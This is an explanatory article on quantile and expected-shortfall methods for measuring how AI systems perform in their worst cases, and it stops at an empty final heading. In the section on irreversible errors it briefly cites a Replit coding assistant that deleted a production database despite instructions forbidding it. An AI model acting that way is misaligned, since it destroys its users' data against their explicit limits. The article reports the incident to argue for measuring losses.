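# Quantile methods for measuring downside risk in AI performance

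## Why a rising average can hide the worst cases

Developers usually sum up an AI system's performance with an average, such as the share of benchmark tasks it completes. Downside risk is how badly the system does in its worst cases, which the average doesn't show. Quantile methods measure this risk by sorting results from worst to best and examining the worst ones separately from the rest. An evaluator can then check whether a new version has improved in the hard cases as well as the easy ones. The methods come from statistics and finance, and they apply equally to language models, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), image recognition, weather forecasting and driving.

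A hypothetical agent works in ten equally common conditions. A condition is a task together with the setting in which the agent attempts it, so booking a flight on a plain website and booking the same flight on a site full of pop-ups are different conditions. A run is one attempt at one condition, and a condition's success rate is the probability that a run succeeds. Testers can only estimate this probability from the share of runs that succeed, called the observed success rate, which can be far from the true rate when there are few runs. For now, this example assumes that testers know the true rates.

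| Condition, worst first | Old version (%) | New version (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| 4 | 65 | 76 | +11 |
| 5 | 70 | 83 | +13 |
| 6 | 75 | 89 | +14 |
| 7 | 80 | 94 | +14 |
| 8 | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| 9 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 10 | 85 | 98 | +13 |
| Mean | 68.0 | 78.2 | +10.2 |

The mean rises by ten points. A person whose work always falls in condition 1 gets nothing.

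If F(x) is the share of conditions with a success rate of x or less, the quantile at level τ, written Q(τ), is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. In the old version, the tenth percentile Q(0.1) is 30%, the median Q(0.5) is 70%, and Q(0.9) is 85%. In the new version, they are 30%, 83% and 97%. Many software packages interpolate between neighbouring values and would return slightly different numbers for such a short list. The lower tail is the worst-performing share of conditions, and the upper tail is the best-performing share. Both terms need a specified share. For example, the lower tail at 20% is conditions 1 and 2.

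A quantile marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get inside it. Suppose condition 1 had collapsed from 30% to zero while the other nine moved as in the table. Q(0.2) would still have gone up, from 50 to 52%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, made this complaint about value at risk, the quantile that banks used to measure portfolio losses, and argued for the average of the worst cases instead. That average is the expected shortfall. For the worst 20% of conditions it goes from 40 to 41% in the table, and in the collapsed version it would fall to 26%. (Their formal case rested mostly on another property, that the risk of a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. That matters for bank capital and hardly at all for a list of success rates.)

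In symbols, the expected shortfall at share α is the average of the quantiles below α:

ES(α) = (1/α) ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from 0 to α.

When the share includes only part of a condition, the integral gives that condition partial weight. The worst 25% of ten conditions is two and a half conditions, so condition 3 gets half weight, and the old version scores (30 + 50 + ½ × 60) / 2.5 = 44%. Averaging everything at or below Q(0.25) would count condition 3 in full and give 46.7%. The distribution of success rates on a finite benchmark always has jumps, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002) explains that most definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ where there are jumps.

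Much of the machine-learning literature uses the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR, but conventions differ. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) sorts losses, so the bad cases are in the upper tail, CVaR at 0.9 covers the hardest 10% of tasks, and a lower value is better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) sorts rewards, so CVaR at 0.2 is the mean of the worst fifth and a higher value is better.

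Lower-tail lag means that performance improves less at low quantiles than at high ones, measured on a stated scale. In the example, performance improves by 0 percentage points at τ = 0.1, 13 at the median and 12 at τ = 0.9.

### Three distributions, each with its own lower tail

So far the sorted values have been success rates for each condition. This is the distribution that can distinguish a system with a real weak spot from one that fails at random. An agent that always succeeds in nine conditions and never in the tenth has a mean success rate of 90%, and so does an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in every condition, but the tenth percentile is zero for the first and 90% for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about accuracy scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and they ran every task five times to get a success rate for each.

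Outcomes over repeated runs of a single condition form a different distribution. If a run can only pass or fail, the tail of this distribution adds no information beyond the success rate. Let f be the probability of failure. When f is at least α, the worst share α of runs are all failures and the expected shortfall is zero; when f is smaller, it is 1 − f/α. Cutting failures from 5% to 3% therefore raises the average of the worst tenth of runs from 50% to 70%, but this is just the success rate rescaled. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the general version: if imperfect runs are rarer than the tail share, the tail average moves exactly with the mean. The tail over runs adds information only when outcomes have degrees, as with a robot that nearly always finishes its job but occasionally damages something.

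Some evaluations pool variation across difficulty levels with variation across random seeds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, each result comes from one difficulty level and one seed, and the tail is the worst fifth of all the results. A poor tail score could come from one hard level or from unlucky seeds across all levels, and the remedies would be different.

The remaining distribution is over a population of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected benchmark scores for thousands of models and estimated the 0.98 quantile of those scores at each level of training compute. At 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the estimate is 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems, so about 98% of models trained with that much compute score 0.54 or lower. Each value in this distribution is a model's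 average over tasks. The lower tail contains weak models, and any quantile can rise while every one of those models still fails in the same hard conditions. From here on, quantiles and tails are over conditions unless stated otherwise.

### What makes a condition favourable

Conditions in which AI systems do well tend to be common in the training data, short, cleanly specified and free of disturbance.

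Models can score far lower on rare material than on common material. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in deliberately strange ones. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but the best result in the strange languages was 11%. On the code-hosting site GitHub, about 685,000 public repositories are tagged Python, against 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two of the strange languages. But rarity explains at most part of the gap, because these languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra stress, and the scores do not follow the repository counts. The 11% was in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, while the models scored zero in Whitespace, which has 125. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)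 cites a gap that owes less to exotic design, from a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks because errors compound, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) argues about tasks that get more tedious without getting harder. If an agent errs in 1% of steps and any error ruins the task, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. Halving the error rate raises these figures to 95%, 61% and 0.7%. The 100-step tasks gain the most percentage points, while the 1,000-step tasks gain less than one. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) only double for the 10-step tasks and rise about 150-fold for the 1,000-step tasks. The same change is therefore a lower-tail lag in percentage points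 and the reverse in odds, which is why the definition requires a stated scale.

Testers can vary how fully a task is specified. *LHAW* (2026) replaced well-specified agent prompts with versions that lacked information, and gave the agent a tool for asking the user. Bengio and colleagues report that irrelevant information in a maths problem can significantly lower accuracy and that a pop-up can disrupt a web task. They also point out that the tasks behind one widely used measure of agent progress lack messy features such as incomplete information. When a benchmark samples mostly favourable conditions, the worst cases are missing from the data, and no statistical method will recover them.

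The gaps described so far are differences in performance level. A lag is a difference in how much performance improves, so a hard condition can be far behind and still be catching up. Several mechanisms might concentrate gains in favourable conditions, but each is a hypothesis.

One possible reason a rising average can hide the worst cases is that networks learn frequent skills first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which a network acquires in order of how often it uses them, and shows that this would reproduce the smooth improvement of language models with scale. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the learning signal under plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, is proportional to a skill's frequency, so a skill that appears a hundredth as often takes a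 hundred times as long to learn. Developers mostly train language models with other optimisers, for which that relation need not hold. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts in which the order depends on which skills are prerequisites for others. If frequency is the reason, performance in rare conditions should improve later, once there is no room left to improve in common ones.

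Another possible mechanism comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A widely used variant called GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns mainly from tasks on which it is inconsistent, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) both explain. *T1* (2026) describes training a terminal agent on tasks so hard that full successes were too rare to teach it anything, so the developers turned to partial credit for each requirement it met.

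With eight attempts per task, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the success rate. This chance is about 8% when p is 1% and 94% when p is 30%. The mechanism could therefore explain why a condition's success rate stays near zero, but it cannot explain condition 1 in the table, which would produce many mixed groups if the developer trained on it at all.

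An average can rise while the worst cases do not improve, perhaps because the developer did not work on them. Sharma and Chopra note that nobody has a commercial reason to train models on languages with no practical use. For the same reason, performance could fail to improve in any condition that few paying customers meet and no popular benchmark contains.

### When the lower tail matters more than the mean

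Unattended use is the clearest case. A person who reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect catches many of the failures, but when an agent issues refunds overnight, each failure reaches a customer. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved less than their accuracy. They remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An agent that must get the same job right every day needs all k of its runs to succeed. The probability of this is called pass^k, and if each run has a 30% chance of success, it is tiny after a few days. Bengio and colleagues add that agents leave people fewer chances to step in, though they also judge that AI systems have generally become more reliable.

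Success rates alone are also not enough when errors are irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant made by Replit, a coding company, that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In a success rate, that deletion counts the same as a badly formatted answer, so outcomes need to be sorted by loss instead. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not summarise the quantity of interest at all. It gives this as the reason nuclear regulators demand redundancy and explicit uncertainty analysis rather than judging safety by expected outcomes.

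Some users always face the hard condition. A mean over conditions describes performance for someone whose condition is drawn at random each time, but many people speak one language, drive in one climate, or work with one company's old software. For a user who asks only about Ethiopian culture, the relevant figure in the study above was 12%, whatever the average over countries.

The mean is often adequate. If an operator runs thousands of jobs across all ten conditions and loses the same small sum on each failure, the total loss depends only on the mean. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, treats tail measures as unnecessary for workflows where success or failure adequately captures the consequences. Tail measures also have a drawback, since an expected shortfall over the worst 1% of outcomes is estimated from roughly 1% of the data.

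A bad condition also matters much less when the user can spot a failure immediately and retry easily. A condition with success rate p then takes 1/p attempts on average. Condition 1 takes 3.3 attempts in both versions, and ten attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Averaged over all ten conditions, the new version reduces the number of attempts from 1.62 to 1.45, and the lack of improvement in condition 1 is only a nuisance. Retrying doesn't help if a condition's success rate is zero, or if the only way to check the result is to do the task again by hand.

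## Comparing two versions across the whole distribution

To find out where in the distribution a new version has improved, an evaluator can subtract the old quantile from the new one at each level:

Δ(τ) = Q_new(τ) − Q_old(τ).

In the ten-condition example, Δ rises from 0 percentage points at τ = 0.1 to 2 at τ = 0.2 and 13 at the median. The average of Δ over all levels equals the change in the mean. Statisticians call the curve of Δ against τ a shift function. *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions* (Wilcox and Rousselet, 2023) recommends comparing several quantiles because this gives a more detailed picture than a single average.

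The table shows three hypothetical successors to the old version. Each raises both the mean and the median by 5 points.

| Successor | Δ(0.1) | Δ(0.3) | Δ(0.5) | Δ(0.7) | Δ(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gain | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Widening spread | −5 | 0 | +5 | +12 | +13 |
| Lower-tail lag | 0 | +2 | +5 | +8 | +10 |

A widening spread also counts as a lower-tail lag, but it is worse for the users at the bottom, whose results decline instead of staying the same.

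On a graph of the two cumulative distributions, Δ(τ) is the horizontal distance between the curves. The vertical distance is the change in the share of conditions that reach a fixed threshold. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, notes that both are widely used for test scores. The two measures can give very different results. In the ten-condition example, eight conditions have a success rate of at least 60% in both versions, so the share reaching 60% does not change, although all eight improved by 8 points or more.

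When both versions run on the same conditions, their results are correlated, and a confidence interval for Δ has to account for that. The R function *shiftdhd* is designed for this case. It computes an interval for each quantile difference by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the difference on many random redraws of the data.

### Better for every user, or for every cautious one

If Δ(τ) is never negative and is positive somewhere, the new version first-order stochastically dominates the old one. Anyone who prefers higher success rates, and whose conditions are drawn at random from the distribution, should choose the new version. The new version in the ten-condition example passes this test even though condition 1 gained nothing. Dominance rules out a loss at any quantile but still allows a severe lag.

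Second-order dominance is weaker and requires only that the expected shortfall be at least as high at every share α. Setting α to 1 gives the mean, so the mean can't fall either. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) explain that a version with this property should be preferred by every risk-averse user, meaning one who values an extra point of success more when the success rate is low. If a developer raised condition 1 of the old version from 30 to 45% but lowered conditions 9 and 10 from 85 to 80%, the result would have second-order but not first-order dominance over the original. A user who needs a success rate of at least 85% would keep the original.

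Often neither version dominates. If performance in condition 1 falls to zero while the other nine conditions improve as before, the average of the worst tenth drops from 30% to zero but the mean rises from 68% to 75.2%, so which version is better depends on the user.

Nitsure and colleagues scored language models on eight automatic measures, using 5,000 samples from an instruction dataset, and combined the measures into one score. The quantile curves did not clearly rank the models, but the expected-shortfall curves did. Flan-T5 came out as the riskiest and ranked close to last on every ordering except mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure, which put it sixth. Each score was for a single response, so a score in the tail may reflect a hard prompt or an unlucky output.

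Dominance is hard to establish from a sample because the inequality has to hold at every level. Nitsure and colleagues therefore use a violation ratio, which is the share of the total squared difference between the two versions' quantiles that comes from levels where the new version is worse. The ratio is 0 if the new version dominates and 1 if the old one does. When they compare just two systems, the one with a ratio below 0.5 ranks higher. The version with the collapsed condition has a ratio of 900/2,188, or 0.41, so it would rank higher despite always failing in one condition out of ten. Its second-order ratio is even lower, about 0.17, because that ratio uses running totals, in which the gains at higher quantiles soon outweigh the collapse. A relaxed dominance test therefore can't replace checking Δ in the lower tail.

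The choice of null hypothesis also matters. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared the language model GPT-4o with people on two tests of emotion recognition. It rejected the hypothesis that people dominate but not the hypothesis that GPT-4o dominates (p = 0.86 on one of the tests), and concluded that GPT-4o dominates. Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence for it, especially in the tails, where there are few data. Nitsure and colleagues propose a test whose null hypothesis is that dominance fails, so a small sample alone cannot lead to a finding of dominance.

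### Following the same condition in both versions

At τ = 0.1, Δ(τ) compares the tenth percentiles of the two distributions, which may come from different conditions. Suppose conditions 1 and 2 swap success rates in the new version, so that condition 1 rises from 30 to 50% and condition 2 falls from 50 to 30%. Conditions 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 9, and 8 and 10 also swap. The sorted list is unchanged, so Δ is zero at every level, but half the conditions have got worse. With ten different success rates, as many as nine could get worse without changing Δ, if the bottom condition rose to the top and each of the others dropped one place.

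An evaluator can see such changes by subtracting the old success rate from the new one within each condition and studying the distribution of these paired differences. After the trades, the worst fifth of the differences are −20 and −5 points, which average −12.5.

Someone who encounters all ten conditions at random loses nothing from the trades, and Δ(τ) describes that person's situation correctly. But if a company's work always falls in condition 2, its success rate drops by 20 points. The paired comparison is therefore the one to use before replacing a system that people already depend on.

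Pairing requires results for both versions on the same conditions. Public leaderboards don't always allow a clean comparison, and *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks often don't establish a winner once an analyst specifies what is being compared, what the two agents share, and the uncertainty. Noise is also a problem because conditions that scored badly by chance under the old version will tend to look improved under the new one (regression to the mean).

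### The expected shortfall of paired differences

In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used paired differences to design and test software. They had Claude Opus 5, a language model, write heuristics, quick decision rules for problems that take too much computation to solve exactly. One problem was deciding which incoming requests to admit to a graphics processor's limited batch, where the existing rule was first come, first served.

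Karimi and colleagues ran each new rule and the old one on the same workload, here a stream of requests, and subtracted the old rule's cost from the new rule's. A positive difference means the new rule did worse. The model developed its rules on two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the test used five later days. The table gives averages over five searches for each objective, as percentages of the magnitude of the old rule's average cost.

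| What the search optimised | Mean improvement (%) | Share of streams made worse (%) | Average cost change, worst 5% of differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8 | 7.5 | +9.2 |
| Mean difference, with hard inputs added | 39.0 | 10.4 | +12.2 |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3 | 0.2 | −4.1 |
| 99th percentile of differences | 8.7 | under 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3 | under 0.01 | −6.0 |

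The rules that optimised the mean rejected low-value requests so that better ones could be accepted later. The losses were concentrated on short streams, where the better requests never came. Adding hard inputs did not help, because the search still averaged over them and large gains elsewhere could offset the losses. Optimising the worst 5% fixed the problem but reduced the mean improvement by more than half. In two other case studies, packing virtual machines and placing servers, optimising the worst 5% produced mean improvements that were 14% and 66% larger, respectively, than optimising the mean did.

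The paired measure also comes with a guarantee. A condition's new success rate is its old rate plus the paired difference, and the expected shortfall of a sum is never worse than the sum of the expected shortfalls. For success rates, this gives

ES_new(α) ≥ ES_old(α) + ES_difference(α).

This is the portfolio property on which Acerbi and Tasche based their case for expected shortfall. It matters here because adding the paired differences to the old version's results gives the new version's results. If the worst share α of the paired differences averages above zero, the new version must have both a better lower tail and a better mean than the old one. Karimi and colleagues apply the same inequality to costs because they wanted to show that the new rule's results came closer to the best possible ones in the worst cases. The best possible result on each workload usually takes too much computation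 to find, but it cancels out of the paired difference.

A quantile of the paired differences can be positive even when the same quantile of the success rates has fallen. For example, an old version might have a success rate of 30% in one condition and 60% in each of nine others. In the new version, one of those nine falls to 30% and every other condition gains one percentage point. The 0.2 quantile of the paired differences is the second-lowest, +1 point, but Q(0.2) of the success rates has fallen from 60% to 31%.

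To certify a finished rule, Karimi and colleagues ran it on about 28,000 fresh workloads in most benchmarks and computed a 99% confidence bound on the average of the worst 5% of differences. They certified 24 of 35 rules, covering six of seven benchmarks. On the seventh, an online packing problem, all five attempts failed.

The bound allows for rare disasters that the sample may have missed. With 28,000 workloads, it assigns the largest possible loss to the worst 0.9% of cases. Karimi and colleagues could often prove that this loss was small, or zero where a program checks its answer against the old rule's and keeps the better one. An evaluator of AI agents rarely has such a proof, and a success rate can in principle fall by 100 points. Under the same formula, with 28,000 conditions and a 5% tail, the worst 4.1% of observed differences would then have to average a gain of more than 22 points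 for the bound to be favourable. This calculation doesn't include any error in the success rates themselves.

A version that fails the paired test may still have improved the tail. As a check, Karimi and colleagues solved 28,000 small server-placement problems exactly. The old rule's worst 5% of shortfalls from the best solution averaged 2,173 cost units. The paired measure guaranteed a reduction of only 6 to 28 units, depending on the run, but the true reduction was 1,685 to 2,157. The bound was loose because the problems with the worst differences need not be the ones with the worst shortfalls.

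### How the scale changes the answer

The success-rate examples so far have measured gains in percentage points. Suppose a new version raises the success rate from 90% to 98% in an easy condition and from 50% to 70% in a hard one. Which condition improved more depends on the scale. A common alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success probability to the failure probability.

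| Scale | Easy condition | Hard condition | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +8 | +20 | Hard |
| Log-odds | +1.69 | +0.85 | Easy |
| Failures divided by | 5 | 1.67 | Easy |
| Chance of ten successes in a row, in points | +47 | +3 | Easy |

Percentage points suit an operator who loses the same sum on every failure. Over 1,000 jobs in each condition, the new version prevents 200 failures in the hard one and 80 in the easy one. The failure ratio suits someone who needs long stretches without a failure. The easy condition goes from one failure in 10 jobs to one in 50, and the hard one from one in 2 to one in 3.3. Log-odds are mainly useful for fitting trends, because they have no upper or lower limit and a straight line through them never predicts a success rate below 0 or above 100%. But they are infinite at exactly 0 or 100%, which is a problem when a condition has only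 five runs, since all five may succeed or all five may fail.

Education researchers had the same problem with school tests. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, examined whether the reading gap between black and white American children widens in the first years of school. On one test's published scale, the gap grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. On another scale that kept every score in the same order, it shrank from 0.24 to 0.06. This second scale was extreme, close to a few large steps. But a smoother scale, chosen to make kindergarten scores track an earlier vocabulary test as closely as possible, also removed the growth (0.24 to 0.19). The 2013 published version also reports that plausible rescalings reverse the growth in one survey and greatly reduce it in the other.

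Bond and Lang list three ways to respond, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation. The strictest is to accept only conclusions that hold on every scale. The sign of Δ(τ) meets this standard because an order-preserving change of scale cannot turn a gain into a loss. First-order dominance therefore also holds on every such scale. In *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, Ho (2009) builds comparisons entirely from order information. In the ten-condition example, five conditions had success rates of 70% or less under the old version, compared with three under the new version. One condition had a rate of 30% or less under each version.

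A lower-tail lag rarely passes this strict test. If the low quantile rose at all from a lower starting point, some order-preserving scale will stretch that part of the range enough to make its gain the larger one. The lag holds on every scale only if the low quantile stayed the same or fell while the high one rose. Condition 1 meets this requirement, but Condition 2 does not, because its low quantile rose from 50 to 52%. Still, it would be hard to justify a scale on which that gain is larger than a rise from 70 to 83%.

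Another response is to assume a shape for the underlying distribution, as choosing log-odds does. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, discuss a similar method that converts pass rates with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It gives the same gap at any pass mark if both groups' scores are normal with equal spread. On American national tests, however, the converted trends varied greatly between pass marks. For the two conditions above, this method gives gains of 0.77 and 0.52, so the easy condition's gain is about 1.5 times the other's, compared with 2 times in log-odds.

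The remaining response is to tie the score to an outcome people care about, such as later earnings. For an AI system, that could be money lost or hours of human review. This approach is usually best when the evaluator knows what decision the comparison will inform. The evaluator should choose an approach before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one that supports either answer.

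### Ceilings

Differences measured in percentage points look larger for conditions in the middle of the range. Ho and Reardon describe this for pass rates, where the gap between two groups is widest when the pass mark lies between them and shrinks towards zero when the mark is very low or very high. For two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, the gap is 20 points when the pass mark is at the midpoint and under 3 points when it is two standard deviations higher.

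Equal gains in log-odds produce unequal gains in success rates. If every condition gains 1 in log-odds, one at 50% rises to 73%, one at 90% to 96%, and one at 99% to 99.6%. In percentage points, the lower tail seems to be catching up fast, but only because the best conditions have little room to improve. The effect reverses near 0%, where a condition at 1% rises to just 2.7% and appears to lag.

Ceilings also limit the paired test. Karimi and colleagues had to exclude an eighth benchmark, on job scheduling, before starting because the old rule was already provably optimal on 35.5% of workloads. No new rule could do better on those workloads, so the worst 5% of differences could never show an average improvement. Likewise, if an old AI system always succeeds in more than 5% of conditions, the worst 5% of paired differences can't average above zero, however much the new system improves in the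 hard conditions.

Changing the scale does not help once a condition has reached 100%. Its measured gain is then zero on every scale, even if the system has become much more capable, and only a harder version of the task could show the difference.

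## Quantile regression as a way to fit lower-tail trends

Comparing two versions gives one difference per quantile. A developer that has released eight versions over several years can instead estimate a trend, such as how many points a year the tenth percentile has gained and whether that is less than the median has gained. Ordinary regression estimates the trend in the mean by fitting the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Quantile regression, which the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, also fits a line but penalizes errors differently, so that the line follows a chosen quantile.

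### The pinball loss

Suppose first that there is only one list of scores, and an analyst has to summarise it with a single number, q. The error for a score y is u = y − q, and its pinball loss is

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1[u < 0]),

where 1[u < 0] equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. A score above q costs τ per point of distance, and a score below q costs 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 both sides cost the same. At τ = 0.1 a score below q costs nine times as much per point as a score above it, which pushes the best q down until few scores are below it.

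The q with the smallest total loss is the τ-quantile. Raising q slightly lowers the loss on each score above it by τ per point and raises the loss on each score at or below it by 1 − τ per point. If a share F of the scores is at or below q, the average loss changes by (1 − τ)F − τ(1 − F) = F − τ per point. The loss therefore falls while F is less than τ and rises once F exceeds τ, so it is smallest where F first reaches τ, which is how the quantile was defined.

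The table checks this on the scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 at τ = 0.25.

| q | Total distance to scores below q | Total distance to scores above q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 120 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 95 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 150 |

The loss is smallest at 40, the lowest score with at least a quarter of the list at or below it. At τ = 0.2, the loss is 40 at every q from 20 to 40, so any value in that range is a solution. Software packages differ in which one they return.

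If the score of 20 fell to zero, the best q at τ = 0.25 would still be 40. The answer depends on whether each score is above or below q, not on how far away it is. This protects the estimate from a few extreme values, but it also means that quantile regression can't detect a collapse among scores already in the tail, for the same reason that a single quantile can't.

### From a number to a line

To fit a trend, the analyst replaces q with a line a + bt, where t is the release date in years, and chooses a and b to minimise the total pinball loss of the errors y − a − bt. The slope b is the yearly change in the τ-quantile. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents the method as this substitution and traces the median version to Boscovich in the mid-eighteenth century.

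Least squares has a formula for the best line. The pinball loss has none, because it has a kink at zero, but a standard trick turns the problem into a linear programme, meaning the minimisation of a linear cost under linear constraints. The analyst splits each error into the distance above the line, p, and the distance below it, m, and then solves:

minimise τ Σp + (1 − τ) Σm, subject to y = a + bt + p − m for every data point, with no p or m negative.

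No solution has both p and m above zero for the same point, since reducing both by the same amount would lower the quantity being minimized. Koenker and Hallock note that linear programming methods solve the problem very efficiently. If the data include at least two different release dates, some solution always passes through at least two of the data points, with roughly a share τ of the points below it.

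With only two release dates, the line can pass through the quantile at each date, and its slope is the shift Δ(τ) from the previous section divided by the time between the releases. With three or more dates, fitting a straight line assumes that the quantile changes linearly over time. Like Δ(τ), the slope doesn't track how individual conditions change.

### A widening spread

In the simplest case, the slopes of the quantiles differ because the whole distribution widens over time. Suppose the conditions' success rates are roughly normally distributed at each date, with a median that rises by 5 points a year and a standard deviation that grows by 4. Statisticians call this a location-scale model. The τ-quantile of the success rates is the median plus z standard deviations, where z is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, so it rises by 5 + 4z points a year.

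| τ | z | Slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −2.05 | −3.2 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 | +2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +5.0 |
| 0.75 | +0.67 | +7.7 |
| 0.9 | +1.28 | +10.1 |

Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean that rises by 5 points a year and a standard deviation that rises by 4. The quantile at level τ then has a slope of 5 + 4z, where z is the standard normal quantile at τ. Least squares would find a slope of 5 and show no sign of trouble, even though the tenth percentile stays almost flat and the second percentile declines. The growing spread is enough to produce this pattern, without any separate change in the hard conditions. Quantile regression fits each τ separately and doesn't assume the pattern, so slopes that depart clearly from 5 + 4z would suggest a problem specific to the tail.

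The pattern can't continue for long. If the median starts at 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ninetieth percentile starts at 63% and would pass 100% in under four years. One remedy is to fit the line in log-odds. Unlike with means, the τ-quantile of the log-odds is the log-odds of the τ-quantile, so an analyst can fit on one scale and convert the fitted values to the other.

Log-odds are infinite for conditions that always fail, but quantile regression can often still be used. The fit depends only on which side of the line each condition falls, so the analyst can give such a condition any log-odds far below the line without changing the result. This stops working once more than a share τ of the conditions have a success rate of zero. The τ-quantile of the success rate is then zero, and the slope stays at zero until there are successes in some of those conditions.

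### Storms and recessions

Climate scientists and economists have used the method where the mean hid what mattered. Elsner, Kossin and Jagger (2008), in *The increasing intensity of the strongest tropical cyclones*, fitted trends to the highest wind speed that each storm reached in its lifetime. Earlier work had concentrated on average intensity, and outside the Atlantic it had found no obvious trend. Elsner and his colleagues found significant upward trends at quantiles above the 70th percentile, reaching 0.3 metres per second per year for the strongest storms, with a standard error of 0.09. (Here the dangerous tail is the upper one.)

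Two features of that work would carry over to AI. First, Elsner and his colleagues had a physical reason to look at the top of the distribution. A warmer ocean raises the maximum intensity a storm can reach, and the strongest storms are closest to that maximum. Second, they estimated wind speeds from a satellite archive in a uniform way, because the ordinary records were unreliable and incomplete. An AI benchmark has the same weakness as those records if its operators change the grader or the agent's tools between releases, and it could then show a trend in the tail caused only by the change.

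The best-known case in economics is growth-at-risk. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, found that when financial conditions in the United States deteriorate, the lower quantiles of future GDP growth fall while the upper quantiles hardly move. The working-paper version uses quarterly growth from 1973 to 2015 and an index that combines 105 measures of financial activity. It regresses growth over the next quarter and the next year on the index and on current growth. In a summary for a wider audience, also titled *Vulnerable Growth* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018), they report that the slope on the index is most negative for the worst 5% of outcomes, and that a few episodes of extremely tight conditions account for most of the negative slope that least squares finds.

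The explanation is again a location-scale model. Tighter financial conditions lower the average of future growth and raise its volatility. Both effects push the lower tail down, but they cancel in the upper tail. In the AI example above, the median and the spread rise together, so their effects cancel in the lower tail and add up in the upper tail.

Adrian and colleagues also checked whether an economist could have seen the risk in time. Starting with data up to 1992, they refitted the model every quarter and forecast the next quarter and the next year. The forecast quantiles were almost identical to those from the full sample, even though the early fits had no data from the crisis of 2007–09. The test was slightly easier than real-time forecasting because they used revised figures that weren't available at the time.

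Later work has raised doubts about the forecasts. In *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl separated the financial variables and found that credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) correlate with the lower tail of growth but give limited advance information about it. A slope at τ = 0.05 can therefore be real but of little use for prediction. Measures of debt outside the financial sector did give an early signal.

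Fitting each quantile separately is also not always the best way to estimate a tail. Adrian and colleagues got the same asymmetry from a simple model with normal errors, whose mean and volatility each depend on financial conditions, though its forecasts were slightly less accurate. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, modeled 116 monthly economic and financial series using a few common factors whose levels and volatilities move together. Their model did better than quantile regression in the tails of inflation and financial variables, and about equally well for real activity. Differences in exposure to the common factors explained 55% of the variation across series in how lopsided their risks were.

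An evaluator with little data could use this approach by estimating one trend for the median and another for the spread, then deriving the tail slopes from them. The estimates would be more stable, but the evaluator would have to assume the shape of the tail, which is what the analysis is meant to determine.

### Testing whether the slopes differ

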